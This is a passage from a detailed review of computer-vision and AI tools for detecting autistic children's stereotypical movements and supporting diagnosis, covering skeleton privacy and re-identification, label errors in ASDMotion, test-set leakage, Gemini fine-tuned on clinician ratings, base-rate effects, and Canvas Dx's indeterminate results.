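Federated learning trains a shared model while each hospital keeps its own data. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. The hospital trains it on its own recordings and returns only the changes to the model's weights. The server averages these changes, giving more influence to hospitals with more data, and sends out the updated model for another round.

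Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Multi-Site Clinical Data*, combined this method with skeletons, so the video is never used in training and the skeletons never leave the site. They call this two-layer privacy protection. To test it, they divided MMASD into three simulated clinics, one each for robot, rhythm and yoga activities, and trained the model for 30 rounds. The model was trained to name the activity, such as drumming or a tree pose, not to detect stimming or autism.

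Ordinary federated learning, which produced a single shared model, averaged 70.3% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for models trained separately at each simulated clinic. The clinics had no activities in common, so they differed more than most real hospitals would. A personalised version, in which each clinic learned how to mix the shared model with its own, reached 87.8%. It raised accuracy on rhythm activities from 65.3% to 78.0%, but lowered it on yoga from 95.4% to 92.7%.

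Sun and colleagues describe this performance as comparable to training on pooled data but give no result for pooled training, so it is unclear how much accuracy hospitals would lose by keeping their data apart. *Uncertainty-Aware Federated Learning for Infant Movement Analysis* (2026) also used an existing public dataset, containing skeletons of 45 typically developing infants. Neither dataset involved hospitals that could not share their data, which is the problem federated learning is meant to solve.

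Keeping recordings in the hospital greatly reduces the number of people who can copy them. But the changes to the model's weights that hospitals share come from the children's data and may reveal something about the children. In other fields, researchers have reconstructed training images from such changes. Hospitals can add random noise to the changes, or encrypt them so that the server has access only to their total, though noise usually makes the model less accurate. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that movement can act as a biometric "fingerprint", but they do not report trying to recover a child's data or identity from what the sites share.

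### Recognising people from skeletons

People can be identified from skeleton data, even without faces or images. Carr, Che and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested this with laboratory recordings of 40 people performing actions in front of depth cameras, which supplied the three-dimensional positions of 25 joints. They trained a classifier on labelled clips of all 40 people, and it identified the right person 75.4% of the time in clips from a different camera, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The researchers attribute such recognition to body proportions and movement style. They also cite a study that identified 55,541 virtual-reality users with 94% accuracy from 100 seconds of head and hand movement.

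These conditions favoured the classifier. It had labelled examples of everyone it had to identify, and the cameras had filmed the same performances from different angles, so it did not have to recognise anyone on another day. Accuracy was lower in two larger datasets, at 67.6% among 106 people and 45.6% among 100. Deciding whether two clips showed the same person was also harder. An earlier program by some of the same researchers was right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

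Their method, MIRAGE, is designed to hide identity while keeping the action recognisable. It adjusts the joint positions in each frame, taking account of the preceding frames. During training, one classifier identifies the person and another recognises the action, and MIRAGE learns adjustments meant to lower the first classifier's accuracy while preserving the second's. The researchers compared it with a method by Moon and colleagues that adjusts each frame separately, and with one that transfers the movement to another person's skeleton. The table shows the results after they retrained the classifiers on the altered data.

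| Skeleton data | Actions recognised | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| Each frame adjusted separately | 88.7% | 69.4% |
| MIRAGE | 83.9% | 43.4% |
| Movement transferred to another skeleton | 55.4% | 12.2% |
| Guessing | 2.0% | 2.5% |

A classifier trained only on unprotected skeletons identified 10.4% of people after MIRAGE had altered the data. That test understates the risk, because someone who has the MIRAGE software can run known recordings through it and train a new classifier on the results. The best of these attacks succeeded 49.3% of the time. Carr and colleagues therefore warn that the method "must not be presented to data subjects as anonymization".

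The protection may also make repetitive behaviour harder to measure. MIRAGE moved each joint by about 21 centimetres on average, and without retraining, existing action classifiers recognised only 37.0% of actions. The study did not test whether these changes preserved the speed, extent or rhythm of hand flapping.

Autistic children filmed at home could be harder to identify than adults filmed in a laboratory, because pose software misses many of the children's joints and their proportions change as they grow. But an attacker might need only one other recording of the child, such as a YouTube video that a parent had posted under their own name. The attacker could extract the skeleton from that video and look for a match in a public dataset.

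### Children with a distinctive movement

Protection varies widely between people, which an average does not show. When Carr and colleagues tested MIRAGE-altered clips with classifiers trained on unprotected data, the typical person was almost never identifiable, but one classifier still recognised one person 43.9% of the time. For seven of the twelve classifiers, the same two people were the easiest to identify. The researchers do not say why, but they caution that protection may differ for movement patterns that are rare in the data.

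A child with an unusual repeated movement may also be identifiable. Barami and colleagues write that autistic people display "distinct and unique" stereotypical movements. Some movements last for years, such as the self-hugging that Goldman and Greene filmed in the same child at ages four and nine. A movement like that could identify a child even after the child's body proportions have changed. A parent or teacher might recognise it in an animated skeleton without a classifier.

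None of these studies tested whether stimming makes children easier to identify, so this is an inference. Many children flap in similar ways, and a child's own movements vary. In the PRISM study, one participant rocked almost twice as fast in one episode as in another, so rocking speed would have been a poor way to identify them. ASDPose could be used to test this, since 78 of its children appear in two assessments. With ethics approval, the group could check how often a classifier matches a child's two assessments, and whether it does so more often for children with rare movements.

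If a movement identifies a child, software cannot easily hide the child's identity while preserving the movement for study. Changing its rhythm or shape enough to disguise the child might also make the data useless for measuring the movement.

### Consent forms and access agreements

Researchers cannot currently guarantee that shared skeletons are anonymous. A consent form would be more accurate if it told parents that the team will remove the child's face, but that someone with another recording of the child might recognise them from how they move. The form should also list any other data that will be shared with the skeletons, such as test scores or a spectrogram of the child's voice. Parents could then agree to share the skeletons but not the scores, or withhold a clip that shows an unusual movement.

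Whether a dataset needs an access agreement depends on what could happen if someone identified a child. The licence for *ASD-FEAT* forbids attempts to identify participants and allows only non-commercial research, but users do not have to sign a data use agreement. Open access makes it easier for small research groups to use the data and check published results. However, a ban on re-identification is hard to enforce when the research team does not know who is using the data.

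With a signed agreement, the team knows who has the data and whom to contact if a family withdraws. The agreement can prohibit users from matching skeletons to online videos or passing copies on, and set a date for deletion. Carr and colleagues recommend such contractual limits, as well as limits on how long recipients keep data. They also recommend restricting access to the anonymising software, since the strongest attacks depend on it. They advise measuring the remaining risk with classifiers retrained on the protected data.

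Researchers can also limit the data each user receives. Someone comparing hand-flapping detectors needs the skeletons and movement labels but not a child's cognitive score, which the researchers could share only with projects that require it.

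## Whether an automated label matches what a clinician would record

Developers usually judge a movement detector by comparing its output with labels that people gave to the same video. A low score can mean that either the software or the people made mistakes. Software can also score well by picking up on something other than the movement, such as the room. Even if a detector found every instance of hand-flapping, a clinician would still have to decide what the movement meant.

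### How ASDMotion finds a movement

ASDMotion has had one of the more demanding tests, because it had to find rare movements in long recordings. Barami and colleagues trained and tested it on the recordings behind ASDPose, 580 hours of video of 241 autistic children. Most of the recordings showed ADOS-2 sessions, and the rest showed language, developmental or cognitive tests. Undergraduates trained by a clinician with more than 15 years of experience had marked 7,352 movements in them. The movements lasted about ten seconds on average and filled roughly 3.5% of the footage. In the median assessment they filled 1.55%, and the child made about one every eight minutes.

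The software extracts a skeleton for everyone in shot, and an object detector then picks out the child so that an examiner's movements, such as shaking a toy, are not counted as the child's. In a test of this step, 95% of the figures the detector labelled as children were children, and it found 92% of the children.

Next, a convolutional network scores each short stretch of the child's skeleton data from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain a stereotypical movement. The researchers took a network that already recognised general human actions and trained it further on 6,597 clips of stereotypical movement and 24,923 clips of other movement, all from 220 of the children.

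ASDMotion searches a recording in overlapping windows of 200 frames. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, so each window lasts 6.7 seconds and starts one second after the previous one. Each frame falls in several windows and receives the highest of their scores. ASDMotion marks every frame that scores at least 0.85, a threshold the researchers call arbitrary, and joins neighbouring marked frames into a single movement.

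Because ASDMotion uses the highest score, one high-scoring window marks all 200 of its frames, so the shortest movement it can record lasts 6.7 seconds. A two-second flap would be recorded as more than three times its actual length. The researchers did not test how accurately the software finds the start and end of a movement.

### Movements that people had missed

The researchers kept the other 21 children out of the training data and tested ASDMotion on their 24 assessments. Compared frame by frame with the students' labels, ASDMotion had a sensitivity of 87.7% but a precision of 36.6%, meaning that nearly two-thirds of the frames it marked fell outside any movement the students had marked.

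Barami and colleagues suspected that the students had overlooked some movements. They cut 1,456 short clips from the test recordings, with equal numbers from four groups: stretches that both ASDMotion and the students had marked, that only ASDMotion had marked, that only the students had marked, and that neither had marked. Two new annotators labelled every clip without knowing whether the software or the students had marked it. They agreed on 90% of the clips, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76.

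Of the clips that had looked like false alarms, 51% did contain a stereotypical movement. The students had also marked some movements that were not there, which accounted for 9.8% of ASDMotion's apparent misses. With the corrected labels, precision rose to 66.8% (95% confidence interval 55% to 72%), sensitivity was 92.5% and specificity was 95.5%.

The software was the same in both tests, so the improvement came entirely from the labels. Applying the correction rates to the whole test set suggests that the students had marked only a little over half of the movement that either they or ASDMotion found. They had trained for the task, but each recording lasted about 40 minutes and usually contained very little stereotypical movement. The researchers describe the work as difficult and boring.

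The students probably also missed movements in the training recordings, which the second round of annotation did not cover. Some of the clips used to train ASDMotion as examples of ordinary movement would then have contained flapping or rocking. Because the researchers picked these clips at random and the movements are rare, perhaps only a few percent were mislabelled.

The same problem could affect any detector whose developers rely on labels from one person watching each video once. If the software finds movements that the annotator missed, it will seem less precise than it is. If it learns to overlook the same movements as the annotator, it will seem more sensitive than it is.

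### Limits of the second check

The annotators' 90% agreement applies to short clips that someone had already cut out for them. Finding a movement in a 40-minute recording is harder, and the students' omissions suggest that agreement on that task would be lower.

Barami and colleagues counted a clip as a movement if either of the two annotators saw one. About 146 clips depended on this rule. For apparent false alarms, the rule favoured the software, so requiring both annotators to agree would probably have lowered the measured precision.

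The sample also differed greatly from the footage. The researchers chose equal numbers of hits and misses, so ASDMotion had originally missed half of the student-marked clips in the sample. Sensitivity calculated directly from such a sample would be around 63%, so the published 92.5% must come from weighting the groups differently, but the researchers do not explain how they did this. Applying their correction rates to the original test results gives a precision of about 69% and a sensitivity of about 94%, close enough to the published figures to suggest that they did something similar.

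The results are least certain for the footage that neither the students nor ASDMotion had marked. It made up most of the recordings, but the researchers sampled only 364 clips from it. They report how many false alarms and misses changed label, but not how many of these clips did. Sensitivity would fall by about eight percentage points for every extra 1% of this footage that turned out to contain a movement.

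### Precision when a child moves less

Precision depends on how common the movements are, just as it depends on how common autism is when software labels children. If the movements fill 3.5% of 1,000 minutes of video, they last 35 minutes. With a sensitivity of 92.5%, ASDMotion would flag 32.4 of those minutes. With a specificity of 95.5%, it would also wrongly flag about 44 of the other 965. About 42% of the minutes it flagged would therefore contain the movements, and this share is its precision.

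| Share of footage with movements | Correctly flagged, per 1,000 minutes | Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 minutes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55% (median assessment) | 14.3 | 44.8 | 24% |
| 3.5% (all the recordings) | 32.4 | 43.9 | 42% |
| 9% | 83.3 | 41.4 | 67% |

The published precision of 66.8% implies that movements filled about 9% of the test footage. This is plausible because the students marked about 31 movements per assessment in the test recordings, compared with 22 in the training recordings, and the second check added many more. The 1.55% and 3.5% figures come from the students' first labels and are probably too low, so precision on those recordings may be somewhat better than the table shows. But if a child rarely makes these movements, most of the video that ASDMotion flags is likely to show something else.

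Researchers who want to measure movement may care more about each child's total than about individual frames. Across the 24 test assessments, ASDMotion's results correlated with the corrected human labels at 0.80 for the number of movements per minute and 0.88 for the share of time they filled. The concordance correlation, which also penalises totals that are consistently too high or too low, was lower, at 0.70 and 0.73. ASDMotion was therefore better at ranking children by how much they moved than at giving the correct amount.

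This makes it more suitable for comparing groups than for following one child. If a child's rocking falls from 3% of a session to 2%, a small change in how often false alarms occur could hide or exaggerate the improvement, because false alarms could fill more than 4% of the recording.

### What the study cannot show about diagnosis

All 241 children were autistic, and the researchers chose children who had scored at least 2 on an ADOS-2 item for repetitive hand movements or stereotyped behaviour. The 95.5% specificity therefore applies to stretches of video without such a movement, not to non-autistic children.

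If the same error rate applied to a child who made no stereotypical movements, ASDMotion would still flag about 1.8 minutes of a 40-minute recording. According to the students' labels, the median autistic child in the study made such movements for only about 37 seconds per 40 minutes. An autism score based on flagged time could easily fail to distinguish these children. Barami and colleagues do not use flagged time this way, and they warn that the software may be less accurate with typically developing children, children with other conditions, older children and recordings from other settings.

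Later researchers have cited ASDMotion or reused its data, but they have not tested the detector on new children, so their work does not show how well it performs outside the Israeli clinics. MBaye and colleagues examined its skeleton clips. They also cite a 2026 method that quantifies stereotypical movements using persistent homology, a mathematical technique for finding loops and other shapes in data. Aslam and colleagues list ASDMotion's results beside their own and object that it counts movements without modelling how they unfold over time. In October 2026, *ASD-FEAT* still cited ASDMotion's 92.5% sensitivity and 66.8% precision as the recent advance in detecting these movements.

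### High accuracy on small sets of online videos

Some newer papers report far better results. Jabbar and colleagues reported 93% accuracy in cross-validation, which means repeatedly training a program on part of the data and testing it on the rest. *Harnessing YOLOv11 for Enhanced Detection of Typical Autism Spectrum Disorder Behaviors* (Noor, Almukhalfi and colleagues, 2025) reports 99% accuracy. These programs had an easier task than ASDMotion, because they sorted selected clips or images in which stereotypical movements were common.

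A program can also do well on such a test by recognising the video. Suppose a recording of a child spinning in a yellow kitchen supplies eight clips for training and two for testing. The program can label both test clips correctly by learning that yellow kitchens go with spinning. This is called leakage, and researchers can largely prevent it by putting all of each child's clips in either the training data or the test data.

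Jabbar and colleagues used the 75 videos of the SSBD, which has no clinical information about the children. Their final test results cover 1,029 items, about 14 per video, so many items must have come from the same video. They kept the mix of behaviours similar in each part of the data but do not report keeping each child's clips in the same part. They also trained on rotated, shifted and enlarged copies of frames. If they made these copies before dividing the data, near-duplicates could have appeared in both the training and test sets.

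The researchers interpret the small variation between rounds of testing, a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, as a sign that the program is robust. But if parts of the same videos appeared in every round, the results would vary little even if the program failed on a new child. The program was also less reliable for some movements than the overall figure suggests, recognising only 69 of 85 spinning items in the final test.

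Noor and colleagues took 13,640 frames from 72 online videos and split them more carefully, keeping all the frames from each video on the same side. Two videos of the same child could still have ended up on opposite sides, and the researchers do not report checking for this.

A bigger concern is that their program, YOLOv11, classifies one frame at a time. A still image of a child with raised hands could show flapping, waving or reaching for a shelf, and it cannot show whether the movement repeats. The program must have relied on clues such as posture or surroundings. An LSTM given sequences of 16 frames was only 70% accurate. The researchers attribute YOLOv11's advantage to its ability to focus on small parts of an image, and the LSTM may have needed more data. Still, if a program can score 99% from single frames, the test is a poor measure of how well it recognises movement.

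The researchers acknowledge that features of the background may have influenced the results. They report a 56% confusion rate between background images and rocking, and say that the program often mistook frames with no relevant activity for rocking. They also call their category for ordinary behaviour "non_autistic", although it describes what a frame shows and not whether the child is autistic, so an autistic child sitting quietly would presumably receive that label.

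Two of Aslam and colleagues' choices tend to inflate accuracy. As described earlier, they took every comparison clip in their main test from one child. In each round, they also kept the version of the network that performed best on the same clips they used to report accuracy. They cite a meta-analysis of 13 autism models for home videos, which found that more than half had never been cross-validated.

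When Aslam and colleagues tested their network on the MMASD recordings, they kept each child's samples together. The network distinguished four activities, such as swinging the arms and shaking maracas, with a balanced accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. This task differed from the main test, so the lower figure does not show how much leakage had inflated the main result.

The researchers also created a severity index for stereotypical movement. It gave consistent results across the two halves of the data, with a reliability of 0.87. But among 20 children it had no significant correlation with ADOS-2 scores for repetitive behaviour (−0.30, 95% confidence interval −0.65 to 0.17). If anything, higher index scores went with lower clinical ones. A study this small could easily miss a modest positive relationship, but there is no evidence yet that the index tracks what an examiner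 records.

### How the frame rate changes the result

Mondal and Washington tested different frame rates on the SSBD's hand-flapping videos. They took 90-frame sequences and gave two kinds of network every frame, every fifth frame and so on, down to a single frame. One network was an LSTM and the other was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which works similarly but has a simpler memory.

| Frames used | Number of frames | LSTM accuracy | GRU accuracy |
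|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 90 | 90.0% | 92.5% |
| Every 5th | 18 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Every 15th | 6 | 97.5% | 98.75% |
| Every 30th | 3 | 95.0% | 81.25% |
| Every 45th | 2 | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| One frame | 1 | 81.25% | 81.25% |

The highest reported accuracy, 98.75%, is probably a misprint. For the same test, the researchers report a precision of 81.1% and a recall of 75%. All the other results fit a test set of 40 flapping clips and 40 others, where those figures would give an accuracy of 78.75%, a difference of one digit. If it is a misprint, the GRU's best accuracy was 95%, using every fifth frame.

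Both networks were right about 81% of the time with only one frame, so much of their accuracy did not depend on movement. Surprisingly, the LSTM did best with every fifteenth frame, which is two frames a second at the usual 30. That is too few to follow the rhythm of hand flapping, which is often faster than once a second. The network may have learned typical arm positions, which could work well on these videos but fail on a child who is waving or dancing.

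The test set had 80 clips, so each clip is worth 1.25 percentage points. The LSTM did better by two clips when it used every fifteenth frame than when it used every fifth. The researchers used a single split of the data and acknowledge that the differences may not be statistically significant. They do not say whether they kept all of each child's clips on the same side of the split.

Aslam and colleagues trained their network on video at the original frame rate, then tested it on clips at half that rate. Balanced accuracy fell from about 89% to 73%, and versions without their irregularity measure fell to 55%, barely better than guessing. A detector that works on its developers' recordings could therefore perform much worse on video from a camera with a lower frame rate. Luo and colleagues say the reliability of video-based movement analysis also depends on the camera angle, the lighting,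 the background and whether anything blocks the view.

### A test that kept children separate

In *Semi-Automated Multi-Label Classification of Autistic Mannerisms by Machine Learning*, Lemler, Kleber and colleagues (2025) reported much lower results on recordings of autistic children from an early intervention study. They used OpenPose to locate the joints and an LSTM to classify the child's movement as flapping, jumping, both or neither. No child appeared in both the training and the test data. They also used nested cross-validation, which keeps the data for choosing a program's settings separate from the data for testing it.

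The accuracy was 70.2%, but the F1 score was 31.8%. Such a gap can occur when one category is much more common than the others. Suppose 70 of 100 clips showed no flapping or jumping. A program that never detected either would be right 70% of the time, but its F1 score would be 82% for the "neither" category and zero for the other three, an average of 21%.

Leakage may explain part of the difference between this result and the 93% to 99% in other papers, but the tasks also differed. A clip of a child jumping and flapping at once is harder to classify than one chosen because it clearly shows a single movement. Clinics would face similar difficulties, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how a comparable program would perform there.

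Lemler and colleagues also report that even after extensive training in behavioural observation, raters do not agree well enough when scoring mannerisms. ASDMotion's annotators reached a kappa of 0.76, but they only had to decide whether a short clip contained a movement, whereas someone who rates a whole session must also judge how frequent or marked the behaviour was. If trained raters disagree about that, software cannot match all of them, and its accuracy will depend partly on whose ratings the researchers use.

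### When a correct movement label misleads

Some activities in an ADOS-2 session, such as blowing bubbles, are meant to be exciting. A four-year-old who jumps and flaps at the bubbles may be making exactly the movement that a detector is designed to label, but a clinician might regard it as ordinary excitement. Another child might flap because the examiner asked them to pretend to be a bird. The skeletons extracted from the two videos could look almost identical, and without sound the software would have no record of the examiner's request.

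The type of movement can also matter. ASDMotion gives all stereotypical movements the same label. Barami and colleagues defend this by arguing that clinicians usually monitor whether the movements occur and how often. But a combined total does not show which movements a child made, and as described earlier, unusual gazing at fingers or objects points to autism more strongly than the other movements do.

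Tics can also resemble stereotypies on video. A tic is usually sudden and brief, often follows an uncomfortable urge, and may give way to a different tic within months. Stereotypies tend to be rhythmic, keep the same form for longer and start before the age of three. Clinicians distinguish them partly by asking when the movement began and what the child feels beforehand, neither of which a short video can show. Barami and colleagues did not test separately whether ASDMotion confuses the two.

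Software that responds to how much a child moves could mistake hyperactivity for autism. *Overlap and Differences of Autism and ADHD* used computer vision to measure how far people's upper bodies, heads, eyes and faces moved between frames in interview videos. After allowing for age, people with hyperactive ADHD moved slightly more on every measure, but autism was not associated with any difference. This suggests that restlessness on camera is a poor sign of autism, though it does not rule out a difference in stereotypies, because the researchers measured the amount of movement and not its repetition.

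### Disagreement about the diagnosis itself

Software that labels children has to match a clinical diagnosis, and experts disagree about how broadly clinicians should diagnose autism. In *Has Autism Spectrum Disorder Lost its Meaning Leading to Misdiagnosis?* (2026), the developmental psychologist Uta Frith argues that looser criteria have diluted the meaning of the diagnosis. A 1966 survey in England put the prevalence of autism at 4 in 10,000, and a recent study of UK schoolchildren put it at 1 in 57. In Sweden, the share of autistic people who also had an intellectual disability fell from 55.8% in 2001 to 6.7% in 2020. *As definition of autism expands* (Whitehouse, Uljarevic and Trembath, 2026) describes how a rare diagnosis for people with limited speech and highly repetitive behaviour came to include people who live independently.

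Frith believes that many people diagnosed in adolescence or adulthood may have a different condition from those diagnosed as young children. She partly relies on a genetic study in which later diagnosis was more strongly linked to ADHD, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. This does not prove that the conditions are different, because two groups can differ genetically and still both be autistic. The National Autistic Society attributes the rise in diagnoses to greater awareness and says that proposals to divide autism into subtypes have no clinical value at present (*Our response to Professor Dame Uta Frith's new paper*, 2026).

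This dispute affects the reference standard for software that labels a child as autistic, but not whether the child flapped in a video. Children diagnosed under narrow criteria would have more severe difficulties and, probably, more visible repetitive movement. A program trained on them might seem to miss many autistic children when compared with today's diagnoses, even if the program had not changed. Two clinics that applied the current criteria differently could also report different accuracy for the same program and the same children.

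The problem may be smaller for toddlers, because Frith mainly questions later diagnoses and thinks the core features of autism would still be recognisable under stricter criteria. She also calls for more careful objective observation, which a reliable movement detector could support. But she writes that she and her colleagues once felt they could recognise autism from a brief first impression, and that this would no longer be true. Developers who train software to classify children from a few minutes of video are attempting a similar judgement.

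A clinician can correct a wrong movement label by watching the clip again, but according to Frith, a mistaken diagnosis of autism is hard to undo and can become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

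## How many children would be wrongly flagged or missed

The number of children whom software would wrongly flag or miss depends on its sensitivity and specificity, and on how many of the children tested are autistic. Even if most of the children a program flags in a specialist clinic are autistic, nine in ten of those it flags could be non-autistic if it screened every toddler in a city.

### Gemini trained on clinicians' ratings

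Honarmand and colleagues tested whether further training would help Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general AI model, judge home videos. Clinicians had watched 595 videos, typically about 90 seconds long, and rated 30 behaviours in each, such as imitation, joint attention and quality of play. The researchers used 400 videos to train the model, 96 to choose the best version and 99 to test it, with no child in more than one group. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights to reproduce the clinicians' ratings. The training data did not include the children's diagnoses.

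The researchers measured agreement with the clinicians using a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Training raised the average from 0.40 to 0.56, and agreement improved on 27 of the 28 behaviours they could compare. It was highest for spoken language, at 0.78. Self-injury and stereotyped language remained difficult to rate, partly because they rarely appear in such short clips. The researchers call the ratings "clinician-grade", but 0.56 is below the 0.60 they cite as the usual threshold for substantial agreement.

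The researchers also asked Gemini directly whether each child was autistic, running every video five times and taking the majority answer. Before training, Gemini identified 16 of the 49 autistic children and wrongly flagged six of the 50 others. After training, it identified 31 and wrongly flagged ten. Sensitivity rose from 33% to 63%, while specificity fell from 88% to 80%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity after training is 49% to 76%.

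Clinicians who judged the same clips were 69.7% accurate, compared with 71.7% for the trained model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians' accuracy and F1 score imply that they identified 25 or 26 of the 49 autistic children and wrongly flagged six or seven of the others. A 90-second clip evidently leaves out much of what a clinician needs, so matching clinicians on this task is a much lower standard than matching a full assessment.

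The results improved when the researchers passed Gemini's 30 ratings to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, and let it make the decision. They had trained it on 7,037 sets of ratings of other children. It reached an accuracy of 76.8% and an AUC of 0.86. Judging by the reported scores, it found 39 of the 49 autistic children and wrongly flagged 13 of the 50 others. It missed eight fewer autistic children than Gemini did on its own but raised three more false alarms. The classifier did about as well with Gemini's ratings as with the clinicians', although a test on 99 children could miss a moderate difference.

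### From 99 children to 10,000

About 1 in 31 eight-year-olds in the United States has an autism diagnosis. Suppose the trained Gemini model screened 10,000 children and the same proportion, about 323, were autistic. At a sensitivity of 63%, it would find 204 of them and miss 119. At a specificity of 80%, it would wrongly flag 1,935 of the other 9,677. Fewer than 10% of the children it flagged would be autistic.

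The table applies the same error rates to three groups of 10,000 children.

| Share of children who are autistic | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% (as in the test) | 3,131 | 1,818 | 1,010 | 76% |
| 30% (a referred group) | 1,898 | 1,102 | 1,400 | 58% |
| 3.2% (1 in 31) | 204 | 119 | 1,935 | 9.5% |

The 58% figure for a referred group is probably too high. All 50 non-autistic children in the test were neurotypical, meaning they had no known developmental condition. The researchers included children with other conditions in the training data but left them out of the test. In a clinic, many non-autistic children have a language disorder, ADHD or a general developmental delay, and software is more likely to wrongly flag these children as autistic.

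Among the 10,000 children, at a prevalence of 1 in 31, the random forest would find 257 autistic children instead of 204, but it would wrongly flag about 2,516 others, so only 9% of its flags would be correct. When a condition is uncommon, this percentage depends mostly on specificity. The test included only 50 non-autistic children, so the true specificity of Gemini's direct answers could be nearer 90%, which would make about 17% of Gemini's flags correct. For half of them to be correct, specificity would have to be about 98%.

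The same arithmetic limits how strongly a single movement can indicate autism. Li and colleagues assume a likelihood ratio of 6.3 for stereotyped movement in their scoring system, which raised a one-in-five chance of autism to 61% in the earlier example. For a child whose chance starts at 1 in 31, the same ratio raises it only to about 17%, so more than four in five children flagged for such a movement would not be autistic.

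A negative result can also seem more informative than it is. About 98.5% of the children Gemini did not flag would not be autistic, compared with 96.8% of the whole group.

### Why balanced test sets hide this

Researchers have good reason to test equal numbers of autistic and non-autistic children, because they need enough autistic children to measure sensitivity. At a rate of 1 in 31, they would have to recruit about 1,500 children to find 49 who are autistic. If the children in a balanced test resemble those the software will later assess, the software's sensitivity and specificity should be similar in practice.

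Precision, the share of flags that are correct, will be lower in a group where fewer children are autistic. In Honarmand and colleagues' test, 31 of Gemini's 41 flags were correct, but that 76% depends on the researchers' choice to make half the group autistic. The F1 score also depends on that choice because precision is part of its formula. Accuracy, the share of all children classified correctly, can rise while precision falls. Among 10,000 children of whom 3% are autistic, Gemini's accuracy would rise from 72% to 79%, although most of its flags would be wrong and a program that flagged nobody would score 97%.

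Small, carefully chosen test sets can also make sensitivity and specificity look higher than they would be elsewhere. *Crowdsourced privacy-preserved feature tagging of short home videos* reports an AUC above 0.98 on a balanced set of 50 videos, for classifiers using behaviour ratings from vetted online workers. In *Abstention and Threshold Identification for Uncertainty Management in Clinical Decision Tools*, Ko, Kline and colleagues (2025) applied four similar classifiers to ratings of 1,031 children. They deliberately mixed videos from homes, clinics, YouTube and a mobile game, and 38% of the non-autistic children had another developmental condition. The classifiers were 62% to 72% accurate on this set.

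Even that test left out some difficult cases. For videos from parents and YouTube, Ko and colleagues included a child only if a clinician who watched the video agreed with the reported diagnosis. This made the diagnoses more reliable but removed children whose behaviour on video did not match their diagnosis. Software would probably misclassify many of these children.

### When a system declines to answer

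A system can reduce both kinds of error by giving some children an indeterminate result instead of classifying them all. Ko and colleagues used two cut-offs instead of the usual one. Children who scored below the lower cut-off were classified as negative, those above the upper one as positive, and those in between as indeterminate.

The classifier the researchers studied most closely had a sensitivity of 66.5% and a specificity of 71.3% with one cut-off. When it could decline to classify up to 30% of children, these rose to 74.5% and 78.8%. When it could decline up to 50%, sensitivity was 86.4% and specificity 74.9%. The researchers chose the best of millions of pairs of cut-offs and measured the results on the same children, so the gains would probably be smaller in a new group.

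Canvas Dx, an aid to autism diagnosis that US regulators have authorised, also gives indeterminate results. Cognoa, a company co-founded by Dennis Wall, makes it for children aged 18 to 72 months whose development worries a parent or health professional. Parents upload two short home videos, and trained analysts, not software, watch them and answer about 30 questions on what the child does. The analysts must have at least a master's degree and five years' experience with autistic children, according to Sohl, Linstead and colleagues (2025), in *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device*. An algorithm then combines their answers with questionnaires from the parent and the doctor. The accuracy of Canvas Dx is therefore weak evidence of how well computer vision would do the analysts' job.

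*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) compared Canvas Dx's results with specialists' diagnoses of 425 children, 29% of whom were autistic.

| Canvas Dx result | Autistic | Other condition | Neurotypical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 63 | 15 | 0 | 78 |
| Indeterminate | 58 | 206 | 26 | 290 |
| Negative | 1 | 42 | 14 | 57 |

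Only 135 children, or 31.8%, received a positive or negative result. The positive results were correct in 80.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 70.3% to 88.8%), and the negative results in 98.3% (90.6% to 100%). All 15 children with a false positive had another developmental or behavioural condition, and one of the specialists had considered five of them autistic.

Canvas Dx had a reported sensitivity of 98.4% because it correctly identified 63 of the 64 autistic children for whom it gave a result. It gave no result for another 58 autistic children, so only 52% of all the autistic children in the study received a positive result.

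Megerian and colleagues also write that without the indeterminate option, sensitivity would fall to 51.6% and specificity to 18.5%. These figures count every indeterminate result as an error. If the algorithm had to classify every child, it would presumably get some of those children right, since even a coin toss would give a specificity of about 50%. The figures therefore show how many children received a correct result, not how the device would perform without the indeterminate option.

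Specialists found that 91% of the children with an indeterminate result had at least one developmental or behavioural condition, and 20% were autistic. An indeterminate result therefore doesn't suggest that a child is developing typically, and these children still needed an assessment. Harvard Health's *FDA approves new autism diagnostic aid* predicts that such results will prompt doctors to arrange one, so the device would save specialists' time mainly on the third of children who get a definite result.

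### Canvas Dx in later use

*Digital Mental Health*, a review of authorised products, reports that 63.0% of 254 children who used Canvas Dx after it reached the market received a determinate result, either positive or negative. Of these results, 92.4% of the positives and 97.6% of the negatives were correct. New cut-offs may explain part of the rise in determinate results. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that changes in 2023 let the device give more determinate results without altering its accuracy.

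The share of correct positives was higher in the later group because 55% of the children were autistic, compared with 29% in the original study. A positive result was about equally strong evidence of autism in both. In the original study, 63 of 122 autistic children and 15 of 303 others had a positive result, a likelihood ratio of about 10.4. In the later group, the figures were 110 of 139 and nine of 115, a ratio of about 10.1. The specialists in the later group based their reference diagnoses on the questionnaires and videos that families and doctors had submitted to the device, rather than examining the children themselves.

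Two smaller studies used diagnoses from clinicians who had seen the children. In one, Sohl and colleagues studied 80 children in primary care, and the device gave a determinate result for 52.5% of them. All of these results matched the clinician's diagnosis, but the clinicians had seen the device's result before deciding, which could have influenced their diagnoses.

Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu (2026), in *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool*, tested the device on 28 children at a specialist clinic in Washington, DC. It classified 22 of them, with one false positive and one false negative. Only five of those 22 children were not autistic, so the study provides little evidence about how often the device wrongly flags children. Two of the six children with an indeterminate result were autistic, and the conditions recorded in this group included developmental delay,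 a language disorder and ADHD.

### Passing uncertain frames to people

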